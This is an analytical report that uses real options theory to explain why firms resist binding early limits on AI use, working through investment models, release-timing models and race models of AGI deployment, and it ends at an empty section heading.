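# Why firms resist early commitments on AI use: a real options account

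## Flexibility, irreversibility and the commitments AI firms are asked to make

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) face requests to limit it before anyone knows what it will be worth or what harm it will do, and they often refuse. In spring 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US film and television writers, asked Hollywood studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts or be trained on WGA members' work. According to a status chart from WGA (2023), the studios rejected the proposal and instead offered annual meetings about advances in technology.

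A firm could refuse like that for several reasons, from cost to distrust of the other side. Economists who study investment have developed another reason, known as real options theory. The right to decide later has value, and a binding limit destroys it. This reason applies even to a firm that bears the other side no ill will and has no present plan to do what it is being asked to rule out.

### What a real option is

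Real options take their name from finance. A call option on a share gives its holder the right, for a set time, to buy the share at a price fixed in advance. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it and gain. Otherwise, the holder can let the option lapse and lose only what the option cost. *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management* (Trigeorgis and Reuer, 2017), a review of the field, bases its definition of an option on this asymmetry, as a right, without an obligation, to take a specified action in the future at a specified cost. A real option is the same kind of right over a business decision, such as adopting, expanding or abandoning a technology. The basic types in the review include options to defer entering a market, grow, change scale, switch suppliers or inputs, and exit.

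Economists took some time to extend the idea of options from shares to business investments. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, trace interest in this to a 1961 observation by Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani, who split the market value of a firm into the earnings of its existing assets and the value of its opportunities to grow. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, then argued that the growth part behaves like a bundle of call options. The firm may pay for a project and receive whatever it turns out to be worth, or it may do nothing. Trigeorgis and Reuer credit Myers with coining the term "real options" in the version published in 1977. By the time Dixit and Pindyck (1994) published *Investment under Uncertainty*, the idea had become a general theory of when firms should invest in equipment, staff or new products.

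*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the main idea with a small example. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year for ever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm builds today, it can expect sales worth $1,100, so the project has a net present value (expected gains minus costs in today's money) of $300. The usual textbook rule, which treats the choice as now or never, is to build. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it spends nothing half the time, and this plan is worth $386 today. The firm gains the extra $86 by deciding after the uncertainty has cleared, and economists call this gain the value of waiting, or option value.

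Waiting is worth more than building now in this example because the future price is uncertain and the factory is irreversible. A cost, a harm or a rule is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or can do so only at a large loss. If either condition were missing, waiting would have no advantage. If the price were certain to stay at $100, the firm would learn nothing by waiting a year and would lose a year's sales, so the project's value would drop from $300 to about $273. If the price were still uncertain but the firm could hand the factory back after a year for the full $800, it would do best to build at once, take the first $100 and return the factory if the price fell. That plan is worth about $414, compared with $386 from waiting.

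Firms can rarely recover the full cost of a real investment. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel, so its resale value falls when demand for steel falls. Firms cannot recover what they spend on advertising, and even new office computers resell for much less than they cost. Institutions can also make investments hard to reverse, as when capital controls stop investors from moving their money, or when the costs of hiring, training and firing make staffing decisions expensive to undo.

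However, a firm that waits forgoes income, and a rival may get in first or a patent may run out. In the widget example, a factory that cost less than $642 would be worth building immediately, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the benefit of anything the firm could learn by waiting. Waiting is therefore not always best. Under the theory, a firm should commit only once the value of an investment exceeds its cost by a sufficient margin, which can be calculated with an exact formula in the simplest cases.

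### A binding limit as an irreversible act

Pindyck writes that a firm "kills" its option when it invests. A firm can also kill the option by promising never to invest, as an AI limit requires. In this report, an early commitment is a binding limit on AI development or use that a firm accepts before it knows the main facts about the technology's value and harm. The firm spends no money when it signs, but it gives up the right to decide later. If the limit binds, the firm cannot recover that right without significant loss.

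In the widget factory example, an owner who signs a promise never to build gives up $386, more than the $300 that building today would bring. If the factory cost $1,150 instead, building today would lose $50, but by Pindyck's formula the right to build next year if the price rises would still be worth about $227. The owner of a technology that does not pay today therefore has a reason to refuse a ban on it, provided there is a fair chance that it will pay later. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) treats the option value that a firm gives up by investing as a sunk cost, as relevant to antitrust analysis as the direct outlay. The same reasoning applies to an option that a firm signs away.

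Myers worked out the cost of the opposite promise, to invest whatever happens. Let V(s) be a project's value in a future state of the world s, I its cost, and q(s) today's price of a dollar paid only in that state. A firm that is free to choose invests wherever V(s) exceeds I, so the option is worth the sum of q(s) × [V(s) − I] over those good states. A firm that has promised to invest must also do so in the bad states, and it loses the sum of q(s) × [I − V(s)] over them. Myers gives this loss as the reason firms rarely commit to future investments. A promise never to invest causes no loss in the bad states but gives up the gain in every good one, which is the option's whole value. A narrower limit gives up the gain only in the states and uses it covers.

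Myers allowed for an exception that also applies to AI commitments. A firm loses little by promising to go ahead with a project that is very unlikely to be worth less than it costs. By the same logic, it should lose little by giving up a use of AI that would hardly ever be profitable. If firms refuse limits to preserve option value, they should readily accept some limits and resist others. A firm that resists every proposed limit equally probably has another motive.

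A firm may still give up an option if the other side offers enough in return. Myers gives the example of loan covenants, which restrict what a borrower may do, for instance in paying dividends. Managers complain about covenants, but shareholders accept them because credit would otherwise be more expensive or harder to get. In Myers's words, they choose "constraints today which rule out behavior which seems rational tomorrow". He compares them to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within hearing of the Sirens.

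A firm that declines to commit this year can usually sign next year, but a firm that signs this year cannot easily withdraw, which makes "not yet" look safe to the firm. It may look different to the people asking for the commitment. A writer whose scripts have already been used to train a model will find it hard to get them out again, so by waiting to keep its own choices open, a firm can limit the writer's.

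### The commitments at issue

The option value at stake depends on the limit an AI firm is asked to accept. These limits differ in who asks for them, what they cover and how firmly they bind. It also matters whether the firm is a developer, which builds AI models, or a deployer, which uses them in its own business. The Hollywood studios were asked to accept limits mainly as deployers. The table gives one demand for each kind of asker. The workers' demand is the one the WGA made, and the others are typical examples.

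| Who asks | Example of a demand | What it limits | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | AI may not write or rewrite scripts | Use | Contract |
| Customers | The supplier may not train models on the customer's data | Training | Contract |
| Governments | No model may go on sale before safety tests | Release | Law |
| The public | A company should not use AI to make decisions about children | Use | Pledge |
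| The firm itself | The firm will hold back any model that passes a set level of danger | Release | Pledge |

Limits on training are the most restrictive, because a developer that does not train a model loses every later use of it. A limit on release lets the developer keep learning about the model in the laboratory, and if the limit ends when the model passes a test, it works more like a delay than a ban. Limits on use are usually narrower. A studio that agrees not to draft scripts with AI gives up, in Trigeorgis and Reuer's terms, an option to switch from one input to another, but keeps its other options.

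Commitments on AI use differ in how firmly they bind. A firm can rewrite a public pledge, with some damage to its reputation. A contract lets another party enforce the limit, but most contracts end or come up for renewal, and the firm can then decide again. A law applies whether or not the firm agrees, and the firm cannot withdraw from it on its own, but the law also binds its competitors in the same jurisdiction. The option-value case for refusing a limit is therefore weakest against a pledge that the firm could quietly revise, and grows stronger the longer and more firmly the limit binds.

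### When a postponed decision is not an option

Trigeorgis and Reuer warn against describing any delay as keeping one's options open. A firm that dabbles in many small projects may hold no clear right to anything, and a firm that regulation, a rival or an earlier contract will force to act has no option either. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) is the best-known attempt to distinguish real options from other choices. Together, these warnings amount to a test of whether a firm has a real option. The firm must hold a credible right, its possible losses must be limited, and it must have a real choice to make later.

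Adner and Levinthal focus on the limit to losses. They argue that splitting one large payment into a series of small ones does not create an option, because the protection comes from being able to stop, and firms are bad at stopping. A team that misses a technical target has shown only that it could not reach the target with that much time and money, so it can always argue that it would succeed with another year or in another market. The organisation also makes stopping hard, because an executive with thirty projects can drop one without much pain, but the manager who runs it may be giving up a career. At one high-technology firm, managers spoke of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally marked for closure but repeatedly allowed to continue.

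They propose fixing the criteria and date for stopping before starting. This works best for well-defined investments such as a foreign plant or a licence, where the firm waits to see how prices or demand turn out, but badly for open-ended technology development, where the firm learns by acting and keeps finding new things to try. Much AI adoption looks like open-ended development. A company that adopts AI to learn what it is good for may reorganise teams and let skills lapse along the way, and by the time it has the evidence, going back may cost more than anyone had planned for.

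McGrath and colleagues, replying in the same journal, found this boundary much too narrow. They argued that an investment has option value if it opens up future choices and gives the firm preferential access to them, and that a firm can be flexible by changing scale or direction as well as by stopping. They also objected that fixing criteria at the outset assumes the firm will learn nothing that would change them. In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) answered that the rules that make a firm good at stopping also make it worse at following up unexpected discoveries, and that their critics were treating this strategic trade-off as a problem of implementation.

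The broader definition probably describes better where firms find value, since companies do profit from discoveries that nobody had planned. But it is too generous for judging a refusal. Almost any use of AI opens up some future choice, so almost any refusal to limit it would qualify as protecting an option, and no evidence could count against the explanation. Under the narrower test, a firm must specify what it is waiting to learn, when it will decide, and what result would make it stop, all of which an outsider can check. An offer of annual meetings with no decision attached provides none of this information. Adner and Levinthal also predict that firms that really manage their investments as options will abandon projects earlier and more often than other firms. A company that turns down a limit on AI in the name of flexibility should therefore be able to point to AI projects that it has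 dropped.

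## The cost of an early commitment to a single firm

Suppose a firm is considering one new use of AI, such as letting a model answer its customers' letters. Next year it will learn whether the use is worth +100 or -60 to it after all costs, and the two results are equally likely. If the firm adopts the use today, it cannot undo the decision. For simplicity, money next year counts the same as money today, and the firm loses nothing else by waiting a year.

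A union now asks the firm to promise never to use AI in this way. If the firm doesn't promise, it can wait until next year, adopt the use if it proves worth 100, and drop the idea otherwise, so it can expect half of 100, or 50. The promise would reduce that to 0, so it costs the firm 50. A manager who sees the choice as now or never would average the two results and conclude that the promise costs only 20.

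The manager's figure is 30 too low because it omits the value of waiting, which is half of the 60 that the firm would lose by adopting a use that turned out badly.

If the outcomes spread further apart, to +140 and -100, the average is still 20, so the manager sees no change. But a firm that can decide next year now expects 70, so the cost of the promise rises from 50 to 70. If both original outcomes instead fall by 40, to +60 and -100, the average becomes -20, but the promise still costs 30, just as a ban on the $1,150 widget factory had a cost.

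Making the technology easier to abandon would not reduce the cost of the promise. If the firm could adopt the use today and drop it next year at no cost, it would gain 100 in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one, so it would again expect 50. It would no longer have a reason to wait, but promising never to start would still cost it 50. That cost falls only if the firm can get out of the promise.

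### How far uncertainty raises the bar

In the example, all the news arrives on one date, but the value of an AI use usually rises and falls for years, and the firm must choose when to invest. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found the best rule for this case. In their model, a firm can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost I at any time for a project worth V. V changes by random percentages, so the firm knows what the project is worth today but not what it will be worth later.

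Suppose the firm picks a trigger value C and invests the first time V reaches it. It will then gain C − I, but only after a wait, so the gain is worth less today. The present value of the plan is (C − I) × (V/C)^b, where b is a number that depends on interest rates and on how much V moves. A higher trigger brings a larger gain and a longer wait. The trigger that balances the two best is

C = b/(b − 1) × I

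In the notation that Pindyck uses for the same model,

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. The payout rate δ is the yearly share of V that the firm forgoes by not yet owning the project. For a firm that has not adopted an AI tool, δ would include the wages and time the tool would have saved. As long as δ is above zero and V is uncertain, b is a finite number greater than 1, so the firm should wait until V exceeds the project's cost by some margin.

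If the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 per cent, the term (r − δ)/σ² is zero. At a volatility of 20 per cent, b is exactly 2, and the firm should invest only when the project is worth at least twice its cost. At 40 per cent, b falls to about 1.37, and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. Pindyck, who uses the same two rates, regards volatilities of 20 or 30 per cent as conservative for many projects.

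The expression (C − I) × (V/C)^b also gives the cost of a permanent ban, because it is the value of a firm's unused right to invest. The table gives the results at the same 4 per cent rates.

| Volatility of V | Invest when V reaches | Cost of a ban when V equals I | Cost of a ban when V is half of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 × I | 13% of I | 1% of I |
| 20% | 2.0 × I | 25% of I | 6% of I |
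| 30% | 2.8 × I | 36% of I | 12% of I |
| 40% | 3.7 × I | 45% of I | 18% of I |

The ordinary net present value rule would put zero everywhere in the last two columns, because a firm gains nothing by paying exactly what a project is worth and loses money by paying double. The gap between the two methods is widest for uses the firm has not adopted. It closes for uses profitable enough that V is above the trigger, because the firm would invest in them at once and a ban costs it V − I under either method.

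These figures depend on conditions that many AI projects will not meet. If the payout rate is very high, waiting is expensive and the firm should go back to the ordinary rule. The opportunity may also disappear. An earlier version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982), included a constant risk that V drops to zero, for instance because someone else brings out a better product, and found that this risk works like an increase in the interest rate. With a 10 per cent yearly risk, the multiple of 2 in the table falls to about 1.5, and the cost of a ban on a break-even project falls from 25 to about 14 per cent of I. Competition can therefore remove much of the value of waiting, as the next section explains.

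McDonald and Siegel also found an exception to the rule that uncertainty makes the option more valuable. If investors dislike risk and the project's value moves with the stock market, more volatility makes them demand a higher return, which can lower the option's value. The discount rate is also hard to choose. Pindyck's method sets it by finding traded assets whose prices move with the project's value, but he warns that none may exist for a product unlike any before it. Many uses of AI are close to that case. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting whether the cost of a ban rises or falls than for estimating its size.

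### Bad news and good news

In the opening example, the gain from waiting was half the possible loss of 60, and the possible gain of 100 did not affect it. This is an instance of the "bad news principle" from Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). As Maoz restates it in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (2004), a firm's willingness to invest now, given what the project earns today, depends only on how severe the possible bad news is.

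If the news is good, a firm that invested early and a firm that waited both end up owning the project, but if the news is bad, only the early investor is stuck with it. An earlier version, Bernanke (1980), turns this into a rule that a manager could apply. A firm should commit only when the cost of another period's delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The rule holds whether investors seek risk or avoid it, so a firm that waits is not necessarily risk-averse.

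The same rule applies to a firm that is about to sign a ban, with the roles of good and bad news reversed. Signing is a mistake if the technology turns out well. In the example, there is a one-half chance that the firm would miss a gain of 100, so it should sign now only if delay would cost it more than 50, for instance through a strike. As in Myers's calculation for a promise never to invest, the bad outcome doesn't affect the cost of the ban. If that outcome were -600 instead of -60, the average payoff would fall to -250, but the ban would still cost 50.

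By this reasoning, a firm that learns of a larger possible loss will adopt more slowly but will resist a ban as much as before. People who want a firm to accept a limit often stress what could go wrong, but the firm's resistance should weaken only if the evidence makes success less likely or less profitable. If the chance of the good outcome dropped from one half to one fifth, the ban would cost 20 instead of 50. Harm to other people does not affect the firm's calculation unless the firm has to pay for it. The later discussion of when early commitment is efficient for society covers this problem.

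The opposite promise, to adopt the use whatever happens, would cost the firm 30 in the example, so the firm may refuse to commit either way. In a similar case in Bernanke's paper, firms in an economy that imports energy do not know how long a cartel of energy exporters will last. They can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they cannot convert one kind into the other. Investment can collapse while the cartel's future is unclear, even though in every period machines look like a better holding than idle resources.

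Limits on a firm's profits don't always change when it invests. Maoz studied rules, such as price ceilings, that reduce profits only when they are already high. If such a rule applies only above the profit level at which the firm would have entered anyway, the project is worth less but the firm enters at the same point. Panteghini and Scarpa (2001), in *Incentives to (Irreversible) Investments Under Different Regulatory Regimes*, reached a related result for regulated companies. Making a company share profits above a set level had the same effect on its investment choices as an ordinary price cap, because sharing reduced the expected profit from investing and the value of the option given up by exactly the same amount.

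An AI rule that reduced the good outcome from 100 to 80 would cost the firm 10 but leave the gain from waiting at 30. The firm would still wait a year and adopt if the news was good. Someone who looked only at adoption would see no effect from the rule, but the firm would have a reason to lobby against it.

Bernanke distinguishes what an investor already knows, what it can find out only after investing, and what it can find out by waiting. Only the last kind makes delay worthwhile, and uncertainty that will not clear soon has no effect on the decision. He illustrates this with an urn of black and white marbles, where each new observation adds one marble and the share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the chance of success. When the urn holds few marbles, one more can change the estimate a lot, so the investor holds back. A firm that has tried AI on only two tasks is in that position,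 unlike a firm with years of records.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

The urn fills without any effort by the investor, and the firm in the opening example also learns at no cost. But a firm that wants to know whether AI can answer its customers' letters will usually have to try it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully today, run a small pilot, or wait, and that sees next year how good AI has become. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software.

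The surplus from a deployed system is the product of the task's importance, the firm's skill in using AI, and the AI's capability. Full deployment has a cost that the firm cannot recover. It earns money at once and teaches the firm something, but the installed system captures only a share ρ of later progress. This share is high if the firm can easily swap in a new model, and low if it has built its work around one supplier's product. A firm that waits spends nothing but learns nothing about its own work. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing directly, but it builds skill that the firm can use if it deploys next year.

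More uncertainty about future AI raises the value of piloting and of waiting, because the firm can decline to deploy if progress disappoints. It does not change the value of deploying today, which depends only on the average outcome.

Tewari finds, surprisingly, that faster expected progress can lead a firm to put off full deployment. Progress raises the value of deploying, piloting and waiting, but by different amounts. A system installed today gains only the share ρ of each improvement, while a firm that waits can gain the whole improvement by installing next year's AI, if it deploys then. Progress therefore raises the value of waiting more than that of deploying today whenever the firm's present skill, times the chance that it will deploy next year, exceeds ρ times the skill it would have after deploying today. The same comparison applies to a pilot, with the higher skill that the pilot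 builds in place of present skill.

In Tewari's example, today's AI has a capability of 1, full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12. The firm's skill starts at 0.8 and rises to 1.0 if it deploys or to 1.2 if it runs a pilot. The table applies his formulas to four expected levels of next year's AI. The first three levels are his, and the last adds a case of faster progress. The final column gives the share of progress that a deployed system must capture for immediate deployment to be the best choice.

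| Expected AI next year | Deploy, ρ = 0.2 | Deploy, ρ = 0.8 | Pilot | Wait | Share ρ needed to deploy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | -0.174 | 0.054 | -0.103 | 0.000 | 66% |
| 1.8 | -0.098 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 73% |
| 3.0 | 0.130 | 1.270 | 1.401 | 0.472 | 87% |

A firm whose system captures 80 per cent of progress should deploy at once at any of the first three rates of progress. At the fastest rate, it does better to run a pilot and deploy next year. As progress speeds up, the share a system must capture to justify deploying at once first falls, because a flexible system gains more from a better future, and then rises, because the pilot gains even more. Tewari found the same U shape, but presents it as a feature of these numbers that need not hold in general.

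The table also shows which limits cost a firm most. For a firm with ρ = 0.2 that expects a level of 1.8, the best choice is a pilot worth 0.117. A promise not to deploy fully this year costs it nothing, because it would not have done so anyway. A permanent ban costs it the full 0.117. A promise to run no pilots, with freedom to deploy next year, leaves it with 0.014, so this promise costs almost nine-tenths as much as the ban. A firm that cares about its options should therefore bargain hardest to keep the right to run pilots.

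The figures rest on an assumption that favours pilots, namely that a pilot adds twice as much skill as full deployment. Tewari grants that a firm may in fact learn more from full deployment. If a pilot added no more skill than deployment, it would be worth about 0.85 at the fastest level of progress, and the firm with ρ = 0.8 would deploy at once. Whether faster progress delays adoption therefore depends on how well firms learn from small trials, which is assumed in the model rather than measured.

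Tewari also assumes that a firm can drop a pilot at no further cost. This seems optimistic, because Adner and Levinthal described managers who kept reviving projects marked for closure. Like Adner and Levinthal, Tewari recommends that a firm set its stopping rule in advance. He leaves out the extra cost of building a flexible system and treats competition only as a fixed penalty for delay.

### Releases that can and cannot be undone

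Developers have a different set of choices because they keep changing a model after releasing it. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models an AI developer that can make two kinds of change. A patch, such as a small retraining, a price change or a minor safety fix, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new base model or a new architecture, costs more and is harder to reverse. The developer tracks a measure of its technical standing and reputation, which drifts at random. It issues a patch if the measure falls to a lower trigger, pivots if the measure rises to an upper trigger, and does nothing in between.

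By the same kind of reasoning as in McDonald and Siegel's rule, the developer lets its position drift some way before it acts, because each change has a fixed cost. Buhai argues that this explains why long quiet spells separate runs of small updates and occasional major launches in AI releases.

The developer also controls how often it publishes test results and safety findings. Around a trigger, its best choice is to announce a short period in which it publishes nothing. Outsiders' opinion of the developer then changes smoothly instead of jumping with each new result, and in the model this leads the developer to act at a definite point instead of wavering between acting and waiting. Buhai predicts that developers should publish less just before a major release and much more when it arrives, and that performance after releases should cluster around two levels, one for patches and one for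 pivots.

Debt should affect pivots more than patches. Creditors who take over a failed developer may have to pay to redo or reverse its last big change, and in the model the value lost through debt is at most the expected present value of that cost. If patches are easy to redo after a takeover, debt should not affect when the developer makes them.

Buhai sets out statistical tests for these predictions but has not yet run them. A drop in publications before a launch would be weak support, since a company that wanted to surprise its rivals would also publish less. The developer's pivot is also hard to interpret as an upgrade, because the equations move it from the top of its range to a lower point in the same range.

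The model does not include limits on AI, but it suggests that some would cost a developer more than others. A developer that gave up patches could never make repairs, including safety fixes. A developer that agreed to hold back new base models for six months would lose nothing if it would not have reached its upper trigger in that time. A commitment to publish safety results continuously would be harder to keep around a major release, when the developer would prefer to say nothing. Buhai proposes that regulators allow short quiet periods if developers announce them in advance and the rules cap their total length.

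### Telling option value from plain cost avoidance

A firm that refuses a limit may simply expect the limit to lose it money. Testing whether option value adds anything to this explanation requires the two to predict different behaviour. If cost avoidance is the only motive, a firm resists a limit in proportion to the profit it now forecasts from the use, and it does not mind giving up a use it expects to lose money on. The table applies both explanations to the opening example.

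| Change to the example | Cost of the limit by forecast alone | Cost of the limit with option value |
|---|---|---|
| None: +100 or -60, permanent ban | 20 | 50 |
| Outcomes spread to +140 or -100 | 20 | 70 |
| Only the bad outcome worsens, to -100 | 0 | 50 |
| The firm will never learn which outcome is true before it must choose | 20 | 20 |
| The ban covers only the first three of ten equal years of use | 6 | 15 |
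| The firm may leave the ban next year by paying 30 | 20 | 15 |

The clearest difference is that, if option value matters, resistance should rise when the possible outcomes spread further apart, even if the forecast stays the same. This should happen only where the firm expects to learn more before it has to choose. Resistance should also survive news that makes the bad outcome worse, which would persuade a firm that looked only at its forecast to give in.

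Resistance should also rise with the length of the limit, but this alone is weak evidence for either account, because a longer limit costs a firm more under both. The two accounts differ on uses that a firm now expects to lose money on. A firm that looks only at its forecast should accept a limit of any length on these uses, while a firm that values its options should accept a short limit and resist a long one. Similarly, a firm that would have waited anyway should not object to a pause that ends before the news arrives.

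Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found that being able to disinvest later generally makes a firm more willing to invest now, and being able to expand later makes it less willing. If a commitment on AI use works like an investment, a firm should be more willing to sign when it can withdraw later, and less willing when it can still sign next year on the same terms.

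In the last row of the table, a firm that pays 30 to leave the ban after good news keeps 70 of the 100, so it expects 35 and the ban costs it 15. The manager who looks only at the forecast of 20 would never pay 30 to leave, and so would see no value in the exit clause. A firm that bargains hard for an expensive way out of a limit therefore acts as though it values the option. If a firm can leave a limit at any time for free, the limit costs it nothing under either account, and a firm that still refuses must have another reason, such as a fear that customers or staff would punish it for leaving.

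## How rivals change the value of waiting

The firm in the last section could wait a year for news about its AI use without losing anything. Now suppose a second firm wants to use AI in the same market, which has room for only one of them. The first to adopt gets the market and bears the loss if the use turns out badly. If both adopt on the same day, each has an even chance of getting the market. The good outcome is still worth 100 with a probability of one half, and both firms will see the news next year. The table gives the firm's expected payoff for three sizes of the possible loss.

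| Firm's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 25 | 0 |
| Adopt now, possible loss 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Adopt now, possible loss 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Adopt now, possible loss 120 | -10 | -5 |

When the possible loss is 40, each firm does better to adopt now whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt and expect 15 each, although each would expect 25 if both waited. A firm without a rival would wait and expect 50. This situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Economists use the term preemption for acting early to stop a rival from taking the prize first.

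When the possible loss is 60, as in the last section, the firm's best choice is to copy its rival. This is a trust dilemma, in which waiting is the better choice only if the firm thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to wait too. When the possible loss is 120, neither firm moves before the news, because even a firm that won the market would lose money on average.

Writers on competition between states disagree about which dilemma describes the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma between players who care about relative capability, so anyone who pauses alone loses ground. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes up the view that it is a trust dilemma, because racing raises the risk of war or loss of control so much that both sides do better if both hold back.

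### How early a race makes firms move

Real firms can move on any day. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms that could each adopt a new technology at any time. The cost of adopting falls over time, which is a reason to wait, but the first adopter earns more until the second follows. If the best day to be first is 1 June, a rival can gain by adopting on 31 May, which makes 30 May attractive to the first firm. The undercutting stops only when the date is so early that leading is worth no more than following. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, showed that the same outcome emerges when firms can act only at fixed intervals, as those intervals shrink. But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late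 date.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, added uncertainty about what the prize will be worth. If the first of two identical firms to invest takes everything, waiting loses its value and both follow the ordinary net present value rule, investing sooner than a lone firm would. But in her model investing only starts a research project, which succeeds at a random time, so a firm that starts second may still win the patent. Both firms may then wait longer than a lone firm would, because whoever invests first sets off a patent race.

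A modest first-mover advantage can be enough to make firms release much earlier. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) considers two developers who each improve an AI system over time, with diminishing returns, and the first to release takes a larger share of the market. With Qi's example values, a lone developer would release after 2.40 units of time, when the system has reached 91 per cent of its possible quality. With two developers and a 70 per cent share for the first mover, release comes at 0.38, with quality at 32 per cent. The same equations give a release at 1.05 even when the first mover takes only 55 per cent. Quality improves predictably in this model, so the race cuts development time rather than option value, but rivals undercut each other's release dates in the same way as in a real options model.

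### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, found that a race can also make players deploy a technology that they expect to lose by. The technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the intellectual work that people do. The players are two states, neither of them averse to risk. AGI has a value V, deploying it costs I, and it proves safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The player that does not deploy receives a share S of the value, which Tan puts near zero. If the AGI is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each player D, whichever of them deployed it. The payoffs are

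Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. If S is zero, leading is better as soon as πV exceeds I, however large D is. A player that compared deployment with no deployment would wait until πV reached I + (1 − π)D. The "suicide region" lies between these two thresholds.

Suppose that V is 40, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 200. The leader expects -18 and the follower -40, so each player would rather lead. Firms deploy once V passes 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 62.5. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to -58 and -80, but the leader is still 22 better off than the follower. Firms therefore still deploy once V passes 12.5, while the break-even value of V rises to 112.5. A worse catastrophe thus widens the range of V in which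 firms deploy at an expected loss.

Tan argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that some people expect to make the players more cautious, would only raise their estimate of D, which has already cancelled out. It could even make them deploy sooner. A player that believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.78 will deploy once V passes 7.5, and doubling D lowers that threshold to 2.5. On this account, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. But a disaster would probably also teach the players that their systems are less safe than they thought. If π fell to 0.5 for both, the basic threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, so a warning shot could still cause some delay in this model.

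A liability that falls only on the player that deploys does not cancel out. The May 2026 revision of Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets the necessary amount at 2D when the winner takes all. A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice, and a liability of 2D makes the leader do the same. In the example, 2D is 400, which moves the leader's threshold to 112.5. A liability of D, or 200, would move it to 62.5, the point at which the leader would break even on deployment without the liability.

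Nobody can post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan therefore presents the rule as a target for severe but survivable disasters, and argues that smaller sums would still delay deployment. The player would have to post the money in advance, and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. The formula, however, assumes that the player pays only if the AGI proves unsafe. If the player were certain to forfeit the money, 2(1 − π)D would be enough, which is 80 in the example.

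The liability restores only a break-even rule, not the full value of waiting. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves it to later work to price the option to wait. By McDonald and Siegel's reasoning, a player who did not fear preemption would wait until the value exceeded break-even by some margin.

### Does the winner have to take all?

A larger share for the follower raises both thresholds, and the lower one eventually reaches the upper one. With the same numbers, the suicide region runs from 25 to about 83 if the follower gets 25 per cent, and from 62.5 to about 104 if it gets 40 per cent. The region closes when the share reaches 44 per cent. The result therefore does not need a winner-takes-all race, and in this example a 60/40 split is enough.

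The present market for AI models looks more like a shared prize than a winner-takes-all contest. Qi notes that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks of one another in November 2025, so a firm could come second and still gain something. The winner-takes-all assumption is a forecast about a future system, but it will still affect the decisions of players who believe it.

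The cancellation also depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player does not. If both could hold back, the leader would compare its payoff of -18 with 0 instead of -40, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan discusses a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, which found that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way.

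However, firms in a race can also show restraint if they watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Each can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

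The outcome depends on the rate of disaster if the firms race. Below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain a safe pace. Above (1 − g)α, unrestrained racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these limits, either outcome can persist. In one example, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the disaster rate is 0.9. A leader that slows down alone earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, even though both firms would gain by slowing down together.

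A larger danger can restrain a race when a firm's caution affects what its rival does, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Tan's model the rival's deployment is fixed, so caution achieves nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits firms better than it fits states facing a decisive military advantage, because firms can see one another's products and expect to compete for years. But Fudenberg and Koh do not predict which outcome firms will reach in the middle range.

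### Why racing firms also refuse limits

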